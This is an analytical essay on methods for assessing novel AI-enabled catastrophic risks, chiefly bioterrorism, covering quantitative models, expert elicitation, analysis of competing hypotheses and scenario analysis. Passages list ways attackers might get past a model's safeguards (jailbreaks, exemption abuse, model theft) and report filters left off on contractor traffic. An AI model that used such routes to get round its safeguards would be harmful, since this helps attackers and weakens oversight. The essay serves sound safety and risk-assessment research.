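# Structured qualitative risk assessment and numerical estimates for novel AI threats

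## What is being compared, and how accuracy is judged for rare events

Risk assessment means judging how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. When a harm has happened many times, analysts can start from its base rate, the frequency of past cases. Insurers, for example, know roughly how often houses burn down before they look at any particular house. A novel threat has no base rate because nobody has observed a closely similar event. Analysts can reason through such a threat in fixed steps and state the result in words. They can also build a model that breaks the harm into parts, estimate a number for each part and calculate the result. A third option is to ask people for probabilities and combine their answers.

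Intelligence analysts, counter-terrorism agencies and psychologists who assess violent offenders have argued for decades over structured qualitative assessment and numerical estimates. The argument now matters to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because they must decide whether to release a model before anyone has seen what people do with it. They need to know when a careful judgement in words serves that decision better than a number.

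### One question, three kinds of answer

Take the question whether a new AI model makes a mass-casualty biological attack materially more likely. People have tried all three methods on it.

*Risk Report* (February 2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, is a structured qualitative assessment, meaning that the assessors follow fixed, written steps and express the risk in words or categories. For each type of catastrophe they fill in the same headings, from the threat and the model's abilities to the safeguards and an overall rating. For known chemical and biological weapons, they list the ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model despite its safeguards: finding a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model past its restrictions), buying one, abusing a trusted customer's exemption, or stealing the model. They judge each route and arrive at a rating of "Very low but not negligible".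 For novel weapons the rating is "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Readers can dispute the reasoning behind these ratings, but they can't tell what probability "low" represents.

A quantitative risk model calculates a probability or an expected loss from numbers attached to the steps of a harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built one for a narrow version of the threat, a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It has six parameters:

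- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share would still be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would take off into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values for the uncertain inputs and records the spread of results. The baseline estimate was 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He then assumed that future AI systems enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, that they also help with planning, and that nobody adds safeguards. The estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Several of the most uncertain inputs, such as how often an attack causes a large outbreak, are the same in both runs, so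 the ratio between the results is more certain than either result, and the heavy overlap between the ranges does not make the rise itself doubtful.

The third method, probability elicitation, obtains numerical probabilities from people or AI models and combines them. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

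These answers are hard to compare because the questions differ. Righetti counts only lone attackers and assumes no new safeguards. The survey covers epidemics that people cause by any route. Anthropic rates the danger from its own models with its safeguards running. Much of the apparent disagreement between methods comes from such differences, which have to be accounted for before anyone can say that one method did better.

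In practice, assessments also combine the methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), notes that risk management standards recognise qualitative, quantitative and "semi-quantitative" measures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts all of them, from a rating such as "moderate" to a probability distribution. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the inputs to its model from a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing what others said. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts express their uncertainty by spreading 100 percentage points over five verbal levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

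By August 2026, Anthropic itself had moved towards combining qualitative ratings with numerical estimates. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's step-by-step figures for novel weapons: a 1–10% chance that a given actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. The high ends multiply to 1 in 500 per actor, so Anthropic's upper figure of 1 in 50 per decade implies about ten actors. The overall verdict on biological risk was still qualitative ("low"), but readers could now check the arithmetic behind part of it. Mowshowitz did, and objected that the chance of use looked far too small.

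### Structure is a separate matter from numbers

Much of the evidence against "qualitative" judgement concerns unaided opinion, in which a knowledgeable person considers a case and says what they think. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes intelligence analysts who express hunches in phrases such as "distinct possibility". Such hunches deserve criticism, but they are very different from an assessment with written steps, a fixed list of questions and a record of the evidence. Unaided opinion can also be numerical, as when an official answers "about 5%" on the spot, using no more method than one who answers "unlikely".

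Mellers and colleagues trained forecasters for a tournament run by the US intelligence community. The forecasters learned to consult several reference classes before the details of the case, to imagine different futures and to guard against overconfidence. These are all forms of structure, and most of them would also help someone who gave their final answer in words instead of numbers. A trained forecaster's percentage therefore differs from an analyst's hunch in both structure and the form of the answer, and if the forecaster is more accurate, the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

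### Rare, novel and unimagined events

A rare event can still have a good record. Mellers and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million, a figure based on counted deaths. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) contrasts natural hazards, which have large historical datasets and decades of validation, with terrorist attacks that nobody has yet seen. Such attacks have essentially no record, and the attackers also adapt to what defenders do.

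Whether a risk is rare or novel does not depend on whether its cause is natural or human, though. The same review describes the delta east of San Francisco, where fragile nineteenth-century levees protect farmland below sea level and much of Southern California's fresh water passes through. An earthquake could breach many kilometres of levee, draw in salt water and stop the supply to Los Angeles for perhaps nine months. Engineers understand each step, but nobody has observed the whole sequence, so there is no historical frequency for it.

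Some philosophers and economists, including Mill and Keynes, doubted that a unique event can have a probability. Bayesians reply that a probability expresses a degree of belief given the evidence, and that people hold such beliefs about unique events whether or not they write them down. Mellers and colleagues weaken the objection further by pointing out that every event is unique if described in enough detail, so the choice of reference class is always a judgement.

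In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty, in which one can list what might happen but cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. John Kay and Mervyn King extended this in 2020 with "radical uncertainty", where the list itself is incomplete because nobody has conceived of some of the outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI in *Dark Speculation* and sort events into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those known only to God. Their example of an imagined event is a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It has never happened, yet the US government has described it street by street and asked insurers to estimate their losses.

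The distinction matters because a probability needs an event space, the set of possible outcomes to which an analyst could assign probabilities. The standard mathematical account requires these outcomes to be separate and describable, though Carpenter and colleagues note that not every theorist accepts that account. An analyst who has thought of four ways an AI system could cause a disaster will divide the probability of disaster among those four. The analyst can add "something else" and give it 5%, but cannot estimate the losses it would cause or choose a safeguard against it. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event one remembers is the worst that could happen.

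### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A good set of probability judgements has two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher ratings to cases that turn out badly than to those that do not. A set of judgements can have either property while entirely lacking the other.

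Suppose that 10 of 100 suspects go on to commit an attack. One assessor gives every suspect a 10% chance. Her estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help the police decide whom to watch. Another assessor gives each attacker 60% and everyone else 40%. He ranks every attacker above every other suspect, although his estimates are poorly calibrated.

The Brier score combines both properties in one figure. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts a 60% chance on Syria's president still holding office at the end of 2016. If he stays, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and if he falls it is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. (Some authors add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.) In the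 suspects example, the first assessor scores 0.09 and the second 0.16, so the first gets the better score even though their ratings are useless for choosing whom to watch. When an event is uncommon, staying close to the base rate is enough to score well.

If a verbal assessment sorts cases into low, moderate and high risk, anyone can later test its discrimination by checking whether the "high" cases turned out worse. Its calibration can't be tested until someone says what frequency each label stands for.

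### Fifty quiet years

For judging how far evidence should move a belief, the most convenient tool is Bayes' rule in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a group is seeking a weapon at 1 to 4, or 20%. She then learns of a purchase that is three times as likely if the group is seeking one as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or about 43%.

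Suppose one analyst puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, a very large difference for policy. If the annual risk *p* stays constant and the years are independent, the probability of *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the analysts can wait fifty years and compare their estimates with what happened.

| | Forecast of 1% a year | Forecast of 0.1% a year |
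|---|---|---|
| Probability of 50 years without an event, if the forecast is right | 61% | 95% |
| Brier score after 50 years without an event | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier score after 50 years with one event | 0.0197 | 0.0200 |

The 50 years without an attack give a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.61, or about 1.57, in favour of the lower figure. Someone who started out undecided between the two analysts would end up only 61% confident in that figure. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 250 years without an attack, and no threat from AI will stay the same for that long. A single attack in any one year would shift the odds tenfold towards the higher figure, but that evidence would come too late for the assessment to serve its purpose.

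The Brier score does no better. If the true risk is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% scores worse than a forecast of 1% by an average of (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. It would take roughly 2,000 independent forecasts for the accumulated difference to reach twice the size of the chance variation. Other scoring rules penalize a confident miss more heavily, but whatever the rule, fifty years without an event favor the 0.1% forecast over the 1% forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.57.

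In 2009, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, concluded that no one can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred, and that people should not rely on a model without validation. The National Research Council quotes this conclusion. JASON advised working on smaller, testable pieces of the problem. Forecasts about AI and biology have since been tested this way twice.

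In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks, but 5.2% did, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the lab. Participants in the earlier survey had underestimated how fast models would improve on written tests. Most expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

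The trial settled little about the outbreak risk itself. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, the median estimate of the yearly risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their estimate. Those who had predicted the trial best had started at 0.18%, not far from the rest. Testing the parts of a forecast separately is worth doing, but somebody still has to judge how those parts bear on the overall risk, and that judgement is not scored.

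### Other ways for a method to be better

If a method's accuracy about the final event mostly can't be tested, the method must also be judged by how much of what could go wrong it covers, how closely assessors agree, how well it resists manipulation, and whether it leads to better decisions.

An assessment can omit a route to harm, and scoring its estimates will not reveal the omission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on a large stream of contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The February assessment came out during that period, and none of its published routes described such a gap, although a footnote mentioned filter outages, which were expected to be rare. A numerical model built on the same list of routes would also have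 omitted the gap.

Agreement is easier to measure with numbers, and it can be poor. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first-round outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Two assessors who both write "low" could be just as far apart without knowing it. Righetti had eleven reviewers supply their own estimates, and their medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%, came close to his. But they had his report when they answered, so this is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

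Verbal assessments reveal a different kind of disagreement, about the reasoning. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI that automates research and found that the argument did not adequately support the rating of "very low". In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) of the RAND Corporation dispute a premise behind many reassuring assessments, that making biological weapons takes tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn only by doing. The trial with novices suggests that mid-2025 models had not removed that barrier for beginners, but it provides little evidence about stronger models or more experienced people.

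Manipulation is a worry wherever the assessor has a stake in the answer, as a developer does when it rates its own product. Outside auditors help less if the developer picks them, pays them and may be able to block publication, as in some early audits that Ziosi and colleagues describe. Verbal ratings are open to manipulation because they are vague. In August 2026 Anthropic moved its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and a reader cannot tell from those words alone whether the risk had doubled or grown tenfold. Numerical estimates can be manipulated too, since anyone who wants a lower result from a six-parameter model can adjust each input slightly. The defence in both cases is to open the assessment to scrutiny, as Righetti did by putting his model online so that readers could enter their own assumptions.

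The methods are all meant to inform decisions, but they help in different ways. A numerical estimate can be compared with a threshold set in advance. OpenAI's safety framework counts $100 billion of damage as severe harm, and Righetti values his 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about that sum. Elicited probabilities can also show how much experts expect a safeguard to reduce risk. The median expert in the 2025 survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if developers also blocked jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A list of attack routes is more useful to an engineer deciding which one to close first. Sometimes analysts who disagree about the risk can still agree on the decision. A safeguard worth its cost at a yearly risk of 0.1% is also worth it at 1%, so the decision doesn't have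 to wait the 250 years it would take to learn which estimate was right.

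## Analysis of competing hypotheses and other structured analytic techniques

Richards Heuer of the CIA and others in American intelligence devised structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for laying out hypotheses, evidence and assumptions. For years analysts could choose whether to use them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, both of which official reviews treated as intelligence failures, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring analysts to use the techniques. Britain made similar reforms after Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

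Some of the evidence for the invasion of Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who lied about working as an engineer for an Iraqi biological weapons programme. Many people blamed the wider intelligence failure on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it. Reformers worried about such failures and wanted written steps to make analysts consider explanations they would otherwise have skipped.

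Intelligence services did very little to find out whether structured analytic techniques worked. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, drew on interviews with managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014. None of their agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Heuer himself had said in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or resources to test them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a "nothing to lose" attitude among the professionals who promote the techniques, who believe that the techniques might not always help but could hardly hurt.

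### What the analyst has to do

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and test each item. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that identifies four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, the paper sets out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in the information, what would follow if it were wrong, and whether it might have been true once but no longer. The same exercise would have required someone at Anthropic to explain why they expected outages of the company's biological filters to be rare.

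Devil's advocacy is a simpler technique in which one person or team argues as strongly as possible against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. Artner and colleagues suggest it for judgements that analysts hold with high confidence, where a group may have stopped listening to other opinions.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the most elaborate of the three. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out its eight steps:

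1. Identify all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can be true together.
2. List the significant evidence, including things one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to separate the hypotheses, and reconsider whether the list of hypotheses is right.
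5. Add up the *inconsistent* ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it ranks first.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the conclusions, including why the other hypotheses lost.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

### A small matrix, and what Bayes' rule does with it

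Ratings usually run from 2 (highly consistent) through 0 (neutral) to −2 (highly inconsistent). Mandel and colleagues give two sets of ratings that show a problem with step 5. An invented case illustrates these ratings. A foreign company has bought large fermenters. Hypothesis A is that it is making a biological weapon, and hypothesis B is that it is making vaccines.

| Evidence | A: weapon | B: vaccines |
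|---|---|---|
| The company bought the fermenters through a front company | 2 | 0 |
| It hired two former weapons scientists | 2 | 0 |
| It ordered a large amount of growth medium | 2 | 1 |
| It turned inspectors away | 2 | 0 |
| A visitor saw no air filtration in the building | −2 | −1 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **−2** | **−1** |

Only the negative ratings count, so B wins. Four items that fit the weapon hypothesis very well make no difference to the result.

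Under Bayes' rule the analyst multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for every item of evidence, whether it supports the hypothesis or counts against it. Suppose the front company, the scientists and the refusal of inspectors are each twice as likely if the company is making a weapon, the growth medium is one and a half times as likely, and the missing filtration is half as likely. If the items are independent, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 6. An analyst who started at even odds should finish at 6 to 1 in favour of the weapon, or 86%.

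Even odds are probably the wrong starting point, though. If one such company in twenty makes weapons, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the final odds are 6 to 19, which is a 24% chance of weapons. Vaccines are the more likely explanation, as they were in the matrix, but because of a base rate that the matrix has no place for. ACH produces a ranking, and when the possible harm is catastrophic, the second-ranked hypothesis may be the one that matters. Telling a minister that there is a 24% chance of a biological weapon is therefore much more useful than saying that vaccines are the most likely explanation.

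Analysts using this technique count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But "this company is making a weapon" is a claim about a single case, and missing air filtration doesn't refute it, since the visitor may have seen the wrong building. The rule does address a real problem, because an analyst can always find plenty of evidence that fits a favourite theory, and some of it, like the large fermenters, fits the other hypothesis too. The remedy is to ask how much *better* the evidence fits one hypothesis than another. Analysts make roughly that comparison in step 4, but in step 5 they discard the evidence in favour of each hypothesis.

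Analysts who agree about the evidence can also rank hypotheses differently because they use the rating scale differently. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5, but they differ in how readily they use −2. The first gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A first. The second gives B a total of −5, which produces a tie. The third gives B three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, and ranks B first. (The paper states the first and third results the wrong way round, but this does not affect the argument.)

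ACH also doesn't define "consistent". Some analysts may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The handbook of Britain's Defence Intelligence uses the first meaning. Its analysts score each item of evidence from 0 to 4 by how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores. As Dhami and colleagues point out, this departs significantly from ACH, although the analysts would believe they were using ACH. It is closer to Bayes' rule because analysts judge how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, but they still add where they should multiply, and they still have no way to include a base rate.

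### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran the fullest test of ACH on working analysts. They recruited 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, who on average were about 28 years old and had been in the job for 14 months. They randomly assigned half to receive ACH training and then use the method. The other half used whatever approach they liked and were trained afterwards.

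Everyone worked on the same invented problem. A region has four tribes, Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned how common each of 12 features was in each tribe. For example, 10% of Acanda and 90% of Conda are under 40. They then learned which features a captured man had and which he lacked, and gave a probability that he belonged to each tribe. (He had taken a truth serum, so nobody had to worry about lies.)

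The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the features as independent within each tribe: 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Ignoring the base rates would make Acanda, the least likely of the four, appear the most likely at 36%, just ahead of Conda at 33%.

The researchers measured accuracy as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones. Analysts using ACH were off by 0.26 on average and the others by 0.21. If ACH had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH did harm. It does make a worthwhile benefit unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval runs from ACH being better by 0.02 to ACH being worse by 0.11. The researchers also checked how well analysts ranked the hypotheses, since defenders of ACH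 might say it is meant for ranking rather than for supplying probabilities. Rankings were poor in both groups, with no real difference between them. The correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it.

The man belonged to exactly one of the four tribes, so the probabilities participants gave for them should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 154% in the group that didn't use ACH and 177% in the group that did, an example of what psychologists call the unpacking effect.

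ACH helped a lot on one measure, which was how well analysts judged the usefulness of each feature for identifying the tribe. The correlation between their ratings and how much each feature really improved the chance of a correct identification was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without. Yet in the ACH group, the analysts who judged the evidence well were hardly more accurate than those who judged it badly, whereas in the other group they were clearly more accurate. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that working along the rows draws attention to what each item is worth, but that the analyst then has to combine the items with a poor scoring rule.

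They also tried correcting the judgements arithmetically afterwards. The first correction, which they call coherentization, replaces an analyst's probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100%. If someone answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 20 points over, so each figure drops by 5. This reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came with groups of only three analysts.

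That 61% reduction makes the analysts look wiser than they were. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers about as much, because random answers average out at 25% for each tribe, which happens to be a decent guess. The table also shows how two answers that require no analysis would have scored on the same problem.

| Answer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.33 |
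| Individual analysts using ACH | 0.26 |
| Individual analysts without ACH | 0.21 |
| Individual analysts, corrected to add up to 100% | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.13 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.10 |
| Average of all 50 corrected analysts | 0.09 |

An analyst who ignored all 12 features and copied the population shares would have come very close to the average answer of the 50 professionals. These base rates alone did better than most individuals' analysis. The average still contained some knowledge, since its ranking of the tribes improved steadily as the group grew, which did not happen with random answers.

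Dhami and colleagues analyzed the written work from the same experiment, so their paper helps explain the result but doesn't replicate it. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took the base rates into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it. Only 5 of the ACH analysts followed the rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 instead added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Nine of them picked the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 analysts without ACH who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about 6 correct answers in either group.

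The experiment therefore tested ACH as recently trained analysts use it, and a group that followed the method more strictly might have got different results. The comparison group also worked systematically. Of its 25 analysts, 16 drew a matrix without being told to, and 20 used some kind of scoring rule. They didn't use ACH's particular rules, and they did no worse than the analysts who did.

Other experiments have been small or discouraging. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) addressed the objection that real evidence doesn't come as exact percentages. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases about graffiti, in which a suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Informants of varying reliability gave the evidence in phrases such as "highly likely". There was no agreed right answer, so the researchers tested whether people's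 judgements were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the phrases. ACH gave no advantage. When two cases were mirror images, people using ACH were if anything a little less likely to give matching answers.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people judged the same hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and the group average was less accurate. In a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. The older results that Artner and colleagues list are more mixed. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no background in intelligence. The Joint Military Intelligence College published two experiments in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one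 and had little effect in the other.

### What defenders say

The most favourable review is Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. It used a random sample of more than 2,000 studies to assess 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Coulthart repeated his conclusion about ACH in a 2017 article, but Mandel and colleagues reject it, arguing that the underlying studies were small, often lacked a proper control group and almost never measured accuracy. Coulthart's own findings also give little support to ACH's distinctive rule of looking for evidence against a hypothesis, since weighing the evidence seemed to matter more. This fits the tribe experiment, where analysts gained from rating the evidence but not from the way ACH combines it. An intelligence service could keep the useful part of ACH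 by filling its matrix with likelihoods and combining them with Bayes' rule.

The evidence for devil's advocacy is stronger but still mixed. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve analysis, but Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate failed to prompt real re-examination and sometimes left people more confident in the view under attack. Coulthart also found that people brainstorm less creatively when they work face to face, so members of a team listing the ways an AI model could cause harm would do better to write their lists separately before they meet.

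The fixed sequence of steps may also get in the way. A web-based experiment compared unaided reasoning, a technique with a set order of steps, and a more flexible one called TRACE. The people using TRACE reasoned best. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment measured the quality of their reasoning, not the accuracy of their forecasts. The fixed technique also wasn't ACH, since it had no matrix and counted supporting evidence. The result is a reason to try looser procedures, but it is only weak evidence about ACH itself.

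Many defenders would say that accuracy in a laboratory is the wrong test of the method. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail showing what the analyst considered and how she reached her judgement. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, adds that reviewers can use such a record to help analysts improve, and that structured methods make misunderstandings with commanders less likely. This is an advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion. But the trail is only useful if it records the reasoning that led to the conclusion, and for 9 of the 25 analysts in the tribe experiment it didn't, although a reviewer who saw the matrix could have spotted the mismatch.

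The other claimed benefit is that the techniques lead analysts to possibilities they would have missed. The best evidence for this is the pilot review by Artner and colleagues of 63 papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. The 18 papers that visibly used a structured technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes. The others tended to offer a single forecast in which current trends continued, and one of them relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge.

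The reviewers gave their own opinions and could see which papers had used a technique. Analysts may also choose structured methods for subjects that already have many possible outcomes, so the techniques may not be the only reason for the favorable opinions. None of the 18 papers was visibly built on ACH. Most used alternative scenarios, and others used lists of warning signs, an assumptions check or historical analogies, so even the most favorable evidence from inside the services supports techniques other than ACH. Of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at one agency, one in three had never used any structured technique. Analysts often tell interviewers that the techniques take too long, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. Use was associated with training and with a belief in the techniques' value.

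### When nobody supplies the hypotheses

The tribe experiment gave the analysts exact base rates and four hypotheses, one of which had to be true. An analyst facing a novel threat has no exact base rates and can't be sure that the true hypothesis is on the list. Mandel and colleagues admit that the task was artificial but see no reason why ACH should help with ill-defined problems when it didn't help with a well-defined one. Their argument is persuasive for the step of combining evidence, which gets harder when the evidence is vague or deceptive.

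The experimental evidence is less persuasive about the rest of the method. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are meant to make analysts look for hypotheses they have overlooked and notice when expected evidence is missing. The tribe problem left almost no need for those steps, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed all four tribes. ACH's neglect of base rates also matters less when no base rate exists. For a novel threat, then, the experiments give good reason to distrust an ACH score but hardly any evidence about whether the exercise produces a better list of hypotheses.

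Language models have made that second question easier to study. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 988 cases from sources such as accident investigations, reports on computer failures and research papers. With the conclusions removed, 15 models proposed hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH and brainstorming. Another model compared the results in pairs, and the wins and losses were converted into ratings similar to those used in chess. Human experts who judged a sample of the pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order.

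The techniques helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest of the 15, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60. Across all the models, initial performance had almost no relation to how much the techniques helped. The techniques sometimes narrowed the list of candidates, which step 1 is meant to widen. Their effects were also modest compared with the differences between models. Replacing Kimi K2.5 with its successor, without any techniques, added nearly 300 points.

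These ratings reflect how well grounded, varied and useful each set of hypotheses looked to the judge, not whether it included the correct hypothesis. Zhong and colleagues also entered the hypotheses from the experts' finished reports anonymously, and those hypotheses ranked fourth, behind three of the models.

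## Scenario analysis

In scenario analysis, analysts take a hypothesis such as "terrorists will use AI to make a chemical weapon" and describe in detail how it would come about, with each event leading to the next. Most of the intelligence papers that Artner and colleagues praised for considering a wider range of outcomes had used some version of this technique. It appeals to analysts facing a threat with no record because they can write a scenario without past cases. But a good story also makes people think the event is more likely.

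### How analysts build a scenario

Scenario writers usually begin with driving forces, the trends and pressures that could shape events. In *Mind Wide Open*, Bryan Caplan quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on consultants who get clients to imagine more futures than they normally would, and then write full stories about the "drivers" that could lead to each one. For chemical terrorism, one driver is the spread of expertise. Carpenter and colleagues note in *Dark Speculation* that few people now both know how to make such weapons and want to use them. A capable AI model could give would-be attackers the knowledge they lack.

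The next step is to lay out the causal chain. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' scenarios, a terrorist gets access to an AI model that designs molecules, uses it to choose a poison, makes the poison in somebody else's laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway on a winter morning. The chain is represented as a graph in which each point is an event and each link records who acted (a person, a machine or nature) and what they did. The graph must include every intermediate event that matters.

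They then look for places where someone could have interrupted the chain of events. Carpenter and colleagues define a "counterfactual" narrative as one in which a different earlier action by a person or machine would have prevented the catastrophe. In the subway story, the developer could watch for requests like the terrorist's, and security agencies could respond by checking laboratories for the materials or warning transit systems. Most of these points also provide a sign that the scenario is under way, such as a suspicious request or missing laboratory stock. An engineer would then assign a probability to every branch, turning the story into an event tree, but the police can use the list of signs without any probabilities.

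Many scenarios leave out some of the steps that lead to the harm. The US government's scenario of a car bomb in Atlanta specifies the weight of the explosive, the wind direction and the street corner, but not how the bombers got their caesium. An insurer can estimate the damage without that information, but it is most of what police would need to know to prevent the attack.

### Exploratory scenarios and the reasonable worst case

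Writers of exploratory scenarios describe several futures without saying which is most likely, and planners check whether their plan would work in each. A health ministry might consider one future in which AI helps attackers a great deal, another in which safeguards keep pace, and a third in which attackers lose interest in biological attacks because cyberattacks have become so easy.

Governments that keep a register of national risks often assess each risk using a single scenario, the reasonable worst case. This is the worst version of an event that officials still find plausible after discarding the very unlikely variants. Britain's National Risk Register works this way. Officials judge the likelihood and impact of that one version, which lets them place floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on the same chart. The likelihood applies only to the severe version, so a reader who sees a low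 figure for flooding may not realise that lesser floods are much more likely.

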